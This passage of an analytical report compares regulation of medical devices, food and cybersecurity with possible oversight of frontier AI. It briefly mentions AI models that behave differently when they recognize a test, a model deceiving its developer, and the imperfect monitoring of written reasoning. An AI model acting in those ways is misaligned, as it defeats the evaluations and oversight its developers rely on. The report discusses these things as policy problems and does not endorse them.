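European law relied more on certificates. The maker of a breast implant hired a notified body, a private organization with official authority to assess devices. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that the notified body audited the maker's quality system, examined the product's design and then issued a certificate. Afterwards, it had to carry out surveillance to ensure that the maker kept to the approved system.

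The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had such a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. In 2010 it emerged that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. It had sold around a million poor-quality implants since 2001, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros*. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* states that the company certified PIP's quality management system, as the law required, and never tested the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was sentenced to four years in prison for fraud, and the French criminal courts treated TÜV Rheinland as one of the victims.

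Women with the implants sued the certifier. Taylor Wessing (2017) describes the case of Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who argued that TÜV Rheinland should have inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records, but had to act if there was evidence that a device might not comply.

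A French court later took a stricter view of what TÜV Rheinland should have noticed. It found that, from 2002, the amount of gel PIP ordered did not match the number of implants it made. An auditor could have found the mismatch with simple arithmetic. For example, a factory that makes 100,000 implants a year, each needing 300 grams of gel, should buy 30 tonnes of gel a year. If its invoices show only ten tonnes of the approved gel, it is putting something else in the implants.

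PIP's certificate covered its procedures, but the danger was in its product. The same gap exists for AI companies with certified management systems, even without fraud. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors' chats for eleven months, and the company's documents could still have described the filters accurately during that time. An auditor could look for such a lapse by comparing the number of conversations with the number the filters checked. This would show whether the filters were running, but not how well they worked.

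Europe has since tightened its device rules, which now require unannounced audits. The audits make fraud harder, although the maker still chooses and pays its certifier.

### ISO 14971 and the infusion pumps

ISO 14971 applies the risk-management cycle to medical devices. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an infusion pump, which delivers a drug to a patient at a set rate, to show why the analysis must cover more than broken parts. A nurse in a hurry can enter the wrong dose, an alarm can be misleading, and a fault that is harmless to one patient can kill another.

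The standard therefore separates a hazard from a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to it. An assessor can estimate the probability that the situation arises and the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose nurses program a type of pump a million times a year and enter ten times the intended dose once in every 10,000. That makes 100 hazardous situations a year, and if 2% of them cause a serious injury, two injuries a year. An alarm that prevents 90% of the overdoses would reduce this to one injury every five years.

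The maker compares the remaining risk with its own acceptance criterion, because ISO 14971 requires one but does not set the level. The maker also has to consider the combined risk from all hazards and use what it learns after the pump goes on sale. If nurses start ignoring the alarm because it sounds too often, the 90% estimate is wrong and the maker has to revise its analysis.

An auditor can confirm that a maker followed these steps without judging whether the risk is acceptable. But regulators and hospitals know a lot about infusion pumps, so they can challenge an implausible estimate. Frontier AI developers can follow the same steps, but outsiders have much less experience to draw on when challenging their estimates.

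Infusion pumps were also one of the main American tests of safety cases. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps, and makers issued 87 recalls. The problems included faulty software and confusing controls. In some pumps, one press of a key could register as several, which might turn a rate of 10 into 100. Many pumps had passed 510(k) review by showing equivalence to an older pump, which does little to rule out a fault that both share.

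In 2010 the FDA began asking makers of new pumps to submit a safety case with their 510(k) applications, and it finalized this advice in 2014. A maker would claim, for example, that its pump would not deliver more than the intended dose, and then explain how the design and test results supported the claim. Makers still had to show equivalence to a predicate device, so the reform added a risk-management argument to a compliance route.

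There seems to be no good published estimate of what the reform achieved. Makers have continued to recall pumps, but the FDA increased its scrutiny of pumps at the same time, which can increase recalls even when pumps are getting safer. For example, the FDA made Baxter withdraw a model with about 200,000 units in use. Adverse event reports are no better a measure, since hospitals miss many events and nobody counts how often they use each pump.

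A better study would compare similar pumps with and without safety cases and count serious dosing errors per million infusions. Regulators who want to know whether safety cases improve AI safety should plan a similar comparison before they require every developer to submit a safety case, because there will be no comparison group if all developers start at once.

### Certifying the developer

Software strained this system because developers often update their software. In 2017 the FDA began a pilot called Pre-Cert to assess developers' general competence. Companies that excelled in areas such as product quality, patient safety and cybersecurity could then get a faster review for their software or, for lower-risk products, skip review before release. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and a small non-profit called Tidepool.

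The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. It concluded that it could not implement the programme under its existing legal powers and that a new approach would need legislation. Congress had told the agency to review devices, and some senators had questioned whether it could replace part of that review with a judgement about a company. The pilot also involved few companies and products, so it did not establish that companies with high marks made safer software.

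Later data give some reason to doubt that a company's standing is a good substitute for evidence about its product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that publicly traded companies made 53% of AI-enabled devices but accounted for 92% of recall events. Among recalled devices, 78% of those from established public companies had no reported clinical validation, compared with 40% of those from private companies. These figures do not show that large companies' devices are worse, because large companies may sell more units and be better at finding faults. The study also did not measure the qualities that Pre-Cert tried to assess.

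### Approving changes in advance

The FDA now has a more limited way to deal with updates. Under a predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorized in 2022, a maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Any change outside the plan goes through the usual process.

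Suppose a company sells software that looks for broken bones in X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new machines if the new version still finds at least 95% of fractures in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms. The plan would not let the company extend the software to look for tumours. Such a plan offers a workable way to decide which updates are "material" enough to need a new certificate, but it depends on the software having a stable purpose and on tests that measure how well the software serves that purpose.

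Recalls give regulators good reason to control changes to devices. Maisel attributes 12% of 510(k) recalls to inadequately controlled changes, such as those to specifications, procedures or suppliers. MedTech Dive reports on research that found a 28% higher risk of recall associated with modifications to devices with premarket approval, though the study could not show that the modifications caused the recalls. It is too early to know whether predetermined plans for changes reduce such problems.

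A frontier developer could use a similar plan for some changes, such as replacing an output filter with one that stops at least as many attacks in an agreed test. A plan that covers a new training run is much harder to write. Developers often train a new model to gain abilities the old one lacked, and they may not know in advance what those will be. A regulator could require a new review whenever certain measured abilities pass a threshold, but abilities that nobody had thought to measure would not trigger one.

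### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,247 entries in December 2025, according to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026). About 94% had 510(k) clearance and 956 were for radiology. Most do one narrow job, such as marking a suspicious area on a scan.

Lee and colleagues matched 950 devices to recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, a total of 182 times. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls, and 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for 510(k) devices in general.

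Recall rates suggest that AI devices are recalled sooner than medical devices overall, but only slightly more often. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five. Maisel's figures for all devices cleared from 2003 to 2009 were 1.6% and 7.4%. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different periods. Better testing before release is most likely to catch the faults that appear early.

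Software design was the largest single cause of recalls of AI-enabled medical devices. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, counted 162 recalls among 878 devices. They traced 42% of the recalls to software design, and makers were still investigating the cause of another 23%. Software design accounted for 7% of recalls for 510(k) devices generally, but a higher share is unsurprising for products that consist mostly of software.

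It is less clear whether clinical studies prevent recalls. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in the raw figures for 903 devices. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one.

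The gap shrank when Ren and colleagues accounted for other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one. The 95% ranges were 1.6–16.8% and 1.2–12.7%, so the data are compatible with no benefit. One difference they accounted for was whether the product included hardware. Makers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a device and 2.1% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this, which may help explain why they found a larger effect.

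Standalone software may be safer, or its faults may be harder to see. People will notice a scanner that overheats, but they may not notice software that misses one more tumour in every thousand scans. A developer can also fix a fault with an update that it never labels a recall, and Lee and colleagues did not count such updates. Both problems would be worse for a chatbot, because its developer can change it overnight and rarely learns what happened to a user who followed bad advice.

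### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The main limit of the comparison with medical devices is that a general-purpose AI model has no specific intended use. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act defines a high-risk system mainly by its intended use, as device law does, but that a general-purpose model can pose a systemic risk because of its capabilities, whatever its developer intended. An infusion pump's stated use determines which patients belong in a trial, what counts as success and how much risk is worth taking. Without a stated use, a regulator has no obvious benefit to weigh against the risk.

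Medical device regulation is a better comparison for single-purpose products built on a general-purpose model than for the model itself. If a company sells a chatbot that advises patients about their medication, a regulator can ask for a trial with clinical endpoints. That trial would give almost no information about whether the underlying model can help someone break into a hospital's computers.

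Effective regulation also depends on whether reviewers can understand the product. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the FDA's accountability as strong, partly because most of the AI devices it has authorized are narrow systems whose performance its reviewers can still assess. As of early 2025, it had authorized no generative AI devices. The FDA's success is therefore weak evidence that a similar agency could judge a frontier model, particularly one that behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

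The regulatory failures in the hip and PIP cases did not depend on the product being physical, so they could recur with AI. Evidence gathered after release is necessary in both fields, but it is easier to collect for devices, because an extra hip operation is easy to recognize and registries record how many patients received each implant.

Removing an implant from a patient requires surgery, whereas a developer can withdraw a hosted model from all its users within minutes. But if the developer has published the model's weights, or someone has stolen them, the developer cannot get the copies back. A regime that lets products onto the market quickly and relies on recalls to correct mistakes is therefore much safer for hosted models than for open-weight ones.

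## What does food safety regulation show?

Food regulators can write a safety requirement for canned food as a time and a temperature because scientists worked out how heat kills one particular organism. Regulators also know the main organisms in raw meat well, but their limit on contamination has not reduced illness in the same way.

### Twelve tenfold reductions

Canned beans, meat and most soups are low-acid foods, with a pH above 4.6. They can carry spores of *Clostridium botulinum*, a bacterium that grows without air and produces the toxin that causes botulism. Its spores survive boiling, but at 121 °C the number still alive falls tenfold in about 0.21 minutes. The standard rule for canning, called the 12-D process, requires enough heat for twelve of these falls in a row:

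12 × 0.21 minutes ≈ 2.5 minutes

The heating cuts the number of live spores by a factor of a trillion. If a billion cans each held a thousand live spores before heating, about one would remain across all the cans.

Canners could not confirm that by testing cans, because they would have to test far too many. Microbiologists instead measured how spores die over a smaller range and extrapolated, much as RoMA extends a bell curve to estimate a neural network's rare errors. The canners' extrapolation is safer because it rests on a physical process that laboratories have measured at many temperatures, and because spores die the same way whether or not anyone is testing them.

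*Principles of Thermal Processing* (2022), training material from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), explains that before using such a rule, a canner has to identify the target organism and measure both its resistance to heat and how quickly heat gets into the food. A specialist calculates a heating schedule from these figures and confirms it with an inoculated test pack, a batch of cans deliberately seeded with heat-resistant spores.

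The temperature must be controlled precisely, because the spores take about ten times as long to die for every 10 °C drop. If a gauge reads 121 °C when the true temperature is 119 °C, 2.5 minutes of heating achieves about 7.6 tenfold reductions in spores instead of twelve, so about 27,000 times as many survive.

According to Lab Manager's *Food Lab Autoclave Sterilization*, American canners must validate their schedule through studies that a recognized specialist conducts or reviews, and file it before they start production. After that, compliance is easy to check. Canners monitor time and temperature, and *Principles of Thermal Processing* (2005) notes that both are easy to control.

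A schedule covers one product, one way of preparing it, one heating system and one type of container. FSIS does not let canners change it without consulting a specialist. A thicker soup heats more slowly, for example, so a schedule set for a thinner one could leave the middle of the can too cool.

Even this rule includes a judgement about acceptable risk. The figure of twelve reductions is a convention that can't be derived from the properties of the spores alone. It has lasted more than 90 years and leaves a very large margin for error.

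### Food for astronauts

In the early 1960s NASA needed food that would not make astronauts ill in space. Paul Lachance's team at first tested the finished food thoroughly and destroyed one batch after another, according to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*. Testing uses up the food, and Food Safety Magazine reports that manufacturers had to test so much that little was left to eat. A crew of three eats about 90 meals on a ten-day mission, but by the rule of three, even finding no contamination in 3,000 meals would show only that fewer than about one in a thousand was contaminated.

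Lachance worked on an alternative with Howard Bauman, a microbiologist at the food company Pillsbury. They adapted a military method for finding how equipment can fail. They looked for the points in production where a hazard could enter or be removed, and took frequent measurements there instead of relying on tests of the finished food. The method became known as hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), and its original three principles later became seven.

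One of NASA's examples is cranberry sauce, whose control points include metal detection, heat treatment and acidity checks. A manufacturer might apply the seven principles to it as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Principle | Cranberry sauce |
|---|---|
| Analyse the hazards | Bacteria on the berries, metal from the machinery, and botulinum spores that could grow if the sauce is not acidic enough |
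| Identify the critical control points | The heater, the metal detector and the acidity check |
| Set critical limits | At least 85 °C for one minute; no metal pieces above 2 mm; pH below 4.2 |
| Monitor | Record the temperature continuously and measure the acidity of every batch |
| Correct | If the temperature drops, hold back the affected sauce, reheat or destroy it, and fix the heater |
| Verify | Check the thermometer against a more accurate one, review the readings and test some jars |
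| Keep records | Save the plan, the readings and the corrections for inspectors |

HACCP involves both risk management and compliance. The manufacturer makes a risk judgement when it decides which hazards matter and what limits will control them. Workers then check whether each batch complies with those limits. Because the manufacturer's decisions depend on the production line, General Mills has a separate plan for each of the three North American plants where it makes the same breakfast cereal. Records also help inspectors, who previously saw only what happened on the day they visited.

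A critical limit is useful only if meeting it controls the hazard. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) divides the validation of a control point into two parts. The plant needs scientific support that the step controls the hazard under stated conditions, and it must demonstrate that it can meet those conditions on its own line. For canning, decades of spore research provide that scientific support.

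American regulators first required HACCP in 1973, for low-acid canned food, after canned soup caused fatal botulism. They did not impose similar rules on most of the food industry until much later.

### The 1996 meat and poultry rule

In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the fast-food chain Jack in the Box made more than 700 people ill and killed four children, according to *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide*. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which runs FSIS, responded with a rule, finalized in 1996, that required every meat and poultry plant to adopt a HACCP plan. Many plants that slaughtered animals or produced raw ground meat also had to meet a *Salmonella* performance standard, a limit on the share of samples that tested positive.

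FSIS based the limit for each product on the national prevalence of *Salmonella* in that product, not on a study of how much *Salmonella* makes people ill, so a plant could pass by being no worse than average. For ground beef, the limit was 7.5%.

Contamination has since fallen substantially. *Developing a risk management framework to improve public health outcomes* reports that the share of ground turkey with *Salmonella* fell from 36.6% in 1998 to 15.6% in 2022. FSIS's *Proposed Regulatory Framework to Reduce Salmonella Illnesses Attributable to Poultry* adds that positive chicken samples fell by more than half between 2017 and 2021. But FSIS also estimates that Americans have had about 1.35 million *Salmonella* infections a year, from all sources, for two decades.

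By 2003 USDA economists had estimated that HACCP cut foodborne illness in the United States by 20%. Data on *Salmonella* hospitalizations give less reason for confidence. In *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009) examined 27,790 hospitalizations of people aged 65 or over between 1991 and 2004. They expected the rate to fall faster once the HACCP rule took effect in 1997, but it fell by about 5% a year both before and after.

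The regional results are harder to explain. In the Pacific states, the decline in hospitalizations sped up from about 1% a year to 11%. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, a decline of about 8% a year stopped. Because the same rule applied everywhere, other influences on illness were probably large. Chui and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not rule out that hospitalizations would have been higher without the rule.

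The country missed its *Salmonella* targets in 2010 and 2020, and in *Tracking Illnesses Caused by Four Foodborne Pathogens Over Four Decades*, Louis, Weller and colleagues (2026) report no detectable change since the latest baseline of 2016–2018. They caution that national surveillance figures could hide real improvement because newer diagnostic tests find infections that doctors used to miss.

Chicken also accounts for only about 17% of foodborne *Salmonella* illness. Even if halving contamination halved the illness from chicken, the national total would fall by only about 8%, which would be easy to miss. But poultry's share of *Salmonella* illness should have shrunk if chicken were causing less of it, and that share instead rose from 19% in 1998–2008 to 23% in 2020. People eating more chicken might explain some of the rise, but I still think the rise is the best evidence that the standard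 was measuring the wrong thing.

One likely reason is that FSIS tested whole chickens, while most people buy chicken in parts. In 2013 only 3.9% of whole chickens tested positive for *Salmonella*, according to *Incidence and Trends of Infection with Pathogens Transmitted Commonly Through Food*, but a 2012 survey estimated that 24% of chicken parts carried it.

The test also recorded only whether *Salmonella* was present. A sample with a few cells counted the same as one with millions, although heavier contamination is more likely to make someone ill. Fewer than 100 of the more than 2,500 types of *Salmonella* are associated with human illness, and three of them cause a third of all cases. A plant could halve its positive results by eliminating mostly harmless types.

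### Supreme Beef and the limits of enforcement

A plant that failed three consecutive rounds of *Salmonella* tests was supposed to lose its inspectors, without whom it could not legally sell meat. *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* tested this power, and Higginbotham (2001) is the appeal court's opinion in the case. Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground beef, adopted a HACCP plan in June 1998. FSIS then found *Salmonella* in 47% of its samples, more than six times the limit.

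In the second round, 20.8% of samples were positive, though Supreme Beef's own tests on companion samples gave 7.5%, exactly the limit. FSIS concluded during the third round that the company would fail again, and prepared to withdraw its inspectors in October 1999. The company sued on the day they were due to leave.

The company argued that the *Salmonella* had arrived in the beef trimmings it bought from suppliers. The court ruled in 2001 that USDA had exceeded its powers, because the law allowed it to act against insanitary plant conditions that made meat harmful, but not to regulate the condition of raw material before it arrived. FSIS tested only the finished product, so it could not tell from the results whether the contamination came from the plant or a supplier. The court also noted that *Salmonella* in raw meat did not make it legally unfit for sale, since normal cooking kills the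 bacteria.

An earlier court had upheld a rule requiring producers of smoked fish to heat it enough to control botulinum spores. Higginbotham saw no conflict with that decision, because the rule prescribed a step inside the plant. The *Salmonella* standard let companies choose their methods, which economists usually consider an advantage. But it also held companies responsible for what they bought, which made it easier to challenge.

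CIDRAP's *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) reported that the ruling left USDA without authority to close a plant for exceeding the Salmonella limit. Inspectors could still collect samples and enforce other requirements, but companies no longer faced the penalty that was meant to make them take the test seriously.

In August 2024, FSIS tried to fix the standard by proposing a new framework for raw poultry. The framework was based on both the amount and type of *Salmonella*, with a threshold of 10 colony-forming units (roughly, live cells) per gram. Poultry that failed would have been legally unfit for sale. Plants would also have had to take paired samples early and late in processing, which would have helped distinguish contamination that arrived with the birds from contamination that the plant had failed to control.

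According to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, FSIS received 7,089 comments on the proposal, mostly from organized letter-writing campaigns. Critics and supporters disagreed about the agency's legal authority, the scientific evidence, the chosen limits and the cost to small producers. FSIS withdrew the proposal in April 2025 to reconsider its approach.

A narrower limit, for Salmonella in breaded stuffed chicken, has a measurement problem. The Daily Intake's *Consumer Reports Requests USDA to Release Information Regarding Salmonella Testing* explains that USDA once considered its test methods adequate but now says they produce too many false positives, especially when contamination is low. A strict limit is hard to enforce if the test is least reliable at contamination levels near the limit.

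Since June 2026 FSIS has offered poultry plants a voluntary pilot in which they can measure *Salmonella* throughout their process or add a validated control point, and in return ask to do less of the routine testing. The food safety lawyer Bill Marler criticized the pilot in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is*: "This one measures. It does not decide." Better data could support a limit that is easier to defend in court, but the pilot does not commit FSIS to setting one.

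European governments intervened earlier in the supply chain, by controlling *Salmonella* in flocks. *Salmonella Control Programme in France* reports that human cases in the EU fell by almost half between 2005 and 2009, and that European health agencies partly credited these programmes. The decline later stopped, so farm controls have not solved the problem either.

### Better evidence from juice

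The FDA introduced mandatory HACCP for juice in 2001, after a 1996 outbreak from unpasteurized apple juice. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, evaluated the rule using national data on illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. They estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year and found its benefits compared favourably with its cost.

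This design deals with a weakness in the hospital study, because a general improvement in hygiene or reporting would affect both groups. It still assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the rule. That is hard to check with only a few years of data from before the rule, especially because one large outbreak can dominate a year's total.

The result is plausible because juice makers can reliably kill the bacteria by heating the juice. They can also record the temperature and hold back any juice that was not heated enough. A company selling raw chicken can wash and chill the bird, but the step that reliably kills *Salmonella* is cooking, which happens in the customer's kitchen, where no inspector sees it. HACCP seems to have worked better where the plant controlled the step that kills the bacteria.

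### Three outbreaks that checks did not prevent

*Salmonella* in products from Peanut Corporation of America killed nine people in 2008 and 2009. *Listeria* on melons from Jensen Farms killed 33 in 2011. Private auditors had given both companies high scores before the outbreaks. In 2024, *Listeria* in Boar's Head deli meat killed ten people after government inspectors had repeatedly found problems at the plant.

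At Jensen Farms, the main weakness was the audit standard. The farm washed its melons without a disinfectant. Federal guidance recommended using one, but the audit scheme did not require it, so the auditor could note its absence and still award a high score. A more diligent auditor applying the same scheme might have done the same.

Peanut Corporation is a clearer case of a bad audit. The company's own tests had found *Salmonella*, and it shipped products anyway. An auditor could have discovered this by comparing the laboratory's results with the shipping records, just as an auditor could have caught PIP by comparing gel purchases with implant numbers. But the company had reason to hide the results, and companies often choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason not to look closely.

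*USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) explains that inspectors repeatedly found violations at the Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, but the failures went unresolved. Stricter standards or more observant inspectors would not necessarily have helped, because nobody used the findings to make the plant fix its problems or stop production.

USDA has changed its testing and enforcement since then. From January 2027, inspectors will take four surface swabs whenever they sample ready-to-eat meat, which should help them find places where *Listeria* persists. A July 2025 plan, described in The Daily Intake's *USDA Announces Launch of a 5 Part Plan to Bolster Food Safety* (2025), sends supervisors back to plants with systemic problems. These visits address the failure at Boar's Head more directly than the extra swabs do, because swabbing achieves little if nobody acts on the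 results.

Some proposals for AI audits try to avoid similar failures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors choose their own criteria instead of only checking those a company selected. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and see confidential evidence. They would also state the conditions under which each finding holds, because a change to an AI system can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. These measures would improve the standards and the audits, but a regulator would still need the power and willingness to stop a developer that ignored a bad result.

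### Control points for AI

HACCP works best when a company knows the hazards and can continuously monitor the points where it controls them. Parts of an AI service meet these conditions. Suppose a developer wants to stop people from using a hosted model to grow a dangerous pathogen. It could treat its output filter as a control point, require the filter to screen at least 99.99% of conversations, and automatically block traffic if the share drops below that.

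A limit like this, applied to all traffic, could have exposed the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters on the first day instead of after eleven months, but only if the company had included its contractors in the analysis. HACCP plans often depend on such mundane details, which an auditor can check without settling any deep question about the model.

The 99.99% figure, however, is like a canner's thermometer reading without the research on how much heat kills the spores. In FSIS's terms, the developer can show that the control runs as planned but has much weaker scientific support for the claim that it controls the hazard.

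The history of the *Salmonella* standard also shows the risk of choosing a limit because it is easy to count. If a regulator limits the share of test prompts that produce a harmful answer, a vague paragraph may count the same as working laboratory instructions. A developer could then halve the share without removing the most dangerous answers. Grading answers by how much they would help an attacker would be better, though it would require more expert judgement. The regulator would also need separate evidence of actual misuse, since USDA learned only from someone else's illness counts that its standard was failing.

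If a company builds a product on another company's model and the product gives dangerous answers, the product's maker could use Supreme Beef's defence and say that the fault came with the model. Testing both the original model and the finished product would help locate the fault, much as paired samples would in a poultry plant, but the regulator would need legal authority over both companies.

HACCP is least useful when the hazard is that the model might deceive its developer, because nobody has a validated limit for deception or a way to measure it continuously. Monitoring the model's written reasoning comes closest, though it is imperfect.

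## What does cybersecurity regulation show?

Cybersecurity is a closer comparison with frontier AI than medical devices or food. Its rules apply to software, which developers change often, and they have to work against attackers who, unlike bacteria, can read the rules and change their behaviour in response. American electricity standards, for example, require fewer security controls at smaller power producers. Someone who helped write those standards warned that attackers could use public information to find these producers and exploit the missing controls.

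AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) recommends learning about adversaries from cybersecurity. One of its examples is FAIR, a method that assesses the attacker and the defences separately. Cyber incidents are also common, so researchers have far more data on them than on AI catastrophes. In the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), 82% of medium-sized and large businesses reported some kind of incident. Even so, there is little evidence about which rules reduce incidents.

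### Target's certificate

Companies that handle payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the major card companies wrote. Those that don't can be fined monthly and lose the right to process cards. Digital Transactions reports that the finance chief of Target, a large American retailer, told the Senate that the company's systems had been certified as compliant in September 2013.

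In November and December 2013, criminals stole about 40 million card numbers from Target, along with the personal details of up to 70 million customers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* put the company's reported costs at $248 million. The attackers had logged in with a contractor's stolen password, and Target's staff had not acted on alarms from its security software. Days after the breach, Target hired experts from Verizon to examine its network. They found that nothing inside the network would have stopped an intruder from reaching every cash register in every store, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2015).

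A certified company can suffer a breach because the assessor missed something, because the company stopped complying after the assessment, or because the standard was too weak. The card industry has tended to blame lapses in compliance. In 2009 a Visa executive said that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. But if investigators treat every breach as a sign of non-compliance, no breach can count as evidence against the standard. A certificate is also of little use to anyone who relies on it for a year if the company may stop complying within two months.

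Other retailers and payment processors have also reported breaches less than a year after passing an inspection. These cases do not show whether certification makes a breach less likely. Almost every company that handles cards has to meet the standard, so there is no obvious comparison group.

### Security problems under perfect compliance

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) read three American standards line by line to find what could go wrong at an organization that followed every word. Assuming full compliance let them avoid the question of whether a company had really complied. Six security researchers first read the tax standard independently and dropped any issue they could not all agree on. Smaller groups then read the other two standards. The researchers rated each issue's probability and severity and combined the ratings into a risk level.

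| Standard | Controls | Issues | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax information (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
| Electric grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 3 | 25 | 60 | 60 |

Four experts who worked with the standards checked 49 of the issues, mostly the more serious ones. They confirmed 36, considered ten plausible and rejected three. Of the three issues the researchers had rated extremely high risk, the experts confirmed one, a rule that lets an agency stop protecting tax data if it obtains the same data from another source. They considered the second plausible, the grid standard's failure to require testing of software updates, and rejected the third, a concern about background checks.

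The experts rejected some issues because organizations usually have defences that the standard does not require. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu et al., 2022) likewise describes organizations adding their own measures to fill gaps in compliance programmes. The 148 issues are therefore weaknesses in the documents, and many organizations will be safer than the documents require. The study did not compare these organizations with others that followed no standard, so it does not show that compliance is useless.

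The most worrying examples from cybersecurity regulation are rules that discourage good security. Under the payment-card standard, a company that used automated monitoring in one area had to pass extra audit checks on it, which a company without such monitoring avoided. Grid operators could be fined up to $1 million a day, even for violations they reported themselves, and one expert thought this discouraged them from looking for problems. A law that fined AI developers for each dangerous behaviour they reported would similarly give them a reason to test less.

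Correcting a bad standard can also be hard. Stevens and colleagues tried nine times in three months to report their findings to the tax agency and received only automated replies. They had more success with the payment-card standard, whose protections had covered only the part of a network that held card data. The next version extended them to the whole network.

### Certified chips and the ROCA flaw

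The Common Criteria is an international standard that covers products such as firewalls, operating systems and the chips in identity cards. The vendor writes a security target, which states what the product is supposed to do and which parts the evaluation covers. An accredited laboratory tests the product against this target. A national authority then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. More than 30 countries recognize the certificates.

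In *SoK*, a review of how these evaluations fail, Patel (2026) stresses that the certificate covers only one version of the product in one configuration, and that vendors can exclude the features customers use most from the evaluation. The search for weaknesses is also limited. Many evaluations look for publicly known flaws and test the product against an attacker with limited time and ordinary equipment. Some high-assurance evaluations consider much more capable attackers, but no procedure can guarantee that an evaluator will find an unknown flaw.

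Chips made by Infineon passed high-assurance evaluations despite the ROCA flaw, which researchers announced in 2017. The chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and it is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from that product. To save time, Infineon's software chose primes with a special structure, which left an attacker far fewer possibilities to search.

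The researchers estimated that recovering a 2,048-bit key would take at most about 100 years on a single processor core. Someone who rented 1,000 cores could do it within about five weeks and then forge the owner's digital signature. Testing whether the chip produced valid keys and signatures would not have revealed the problem, because the keys worked normally.

Estonia used the vulnerable chips in its national identity cards, which citizens can use to vote online. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a warning sent to EU members in June 2017 that named two affected products from another company. The Estonian government did not learn that its cards were affected until early September, shortly before local elections. Janovsky and colleagues later used links between certificates to trace more than a hundred products related to the two in the warning. Even this search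 missed Estonia's card, which used a different certified chip with the same faulty software.

AI products could have a similar problem, since many companies build on the same few models. Recording which model each product contains would help more than certifying each product.

### What happened to certified products later

Janovsky and colleagues also examined 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, using software to check them against a public database of security flaws. They found at least one flaw for 362 of the products (6.8%). The true share is probably higher, because the software could match only 684 of the certificates to any product in the database, and makers of smart cards rarely report flaws there.

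Of the flaws found, 59% became public after certification, which is unsurprising because people keep finding flaws for as long as they use a product. The other 41% were public before certification, so a search of public sources could have found them, although some may not have mattered in the certified configuration. One vendor took three years after certification to fix three flaws that were already public when its product was certified.

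Products certified to a higher assurance level had flaws that were less severe on average (a rank correlation of −0.28, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), but they did not have significantly fewer flaws (−0.02). Stricter evaluation may have prevented some of the worst mistakes. The difference may also reflect the kinds of products for which vendors seek higher levels. The study did not compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

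Certification can also discourage security updates. Patel explains that when a vendor fixes a flaw, customers can either install the fix and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with its known flaw. A certificate can be extended to cover minor updates, but attackers often move faster than that process. Approved change plans like those for medical devices could help, but only with changes that the vendor can foresee. An AI certificate would make a model less safe if it discouraged the developer from replacing a broken filter.

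### Does Cyber Essentials reduce attacks?

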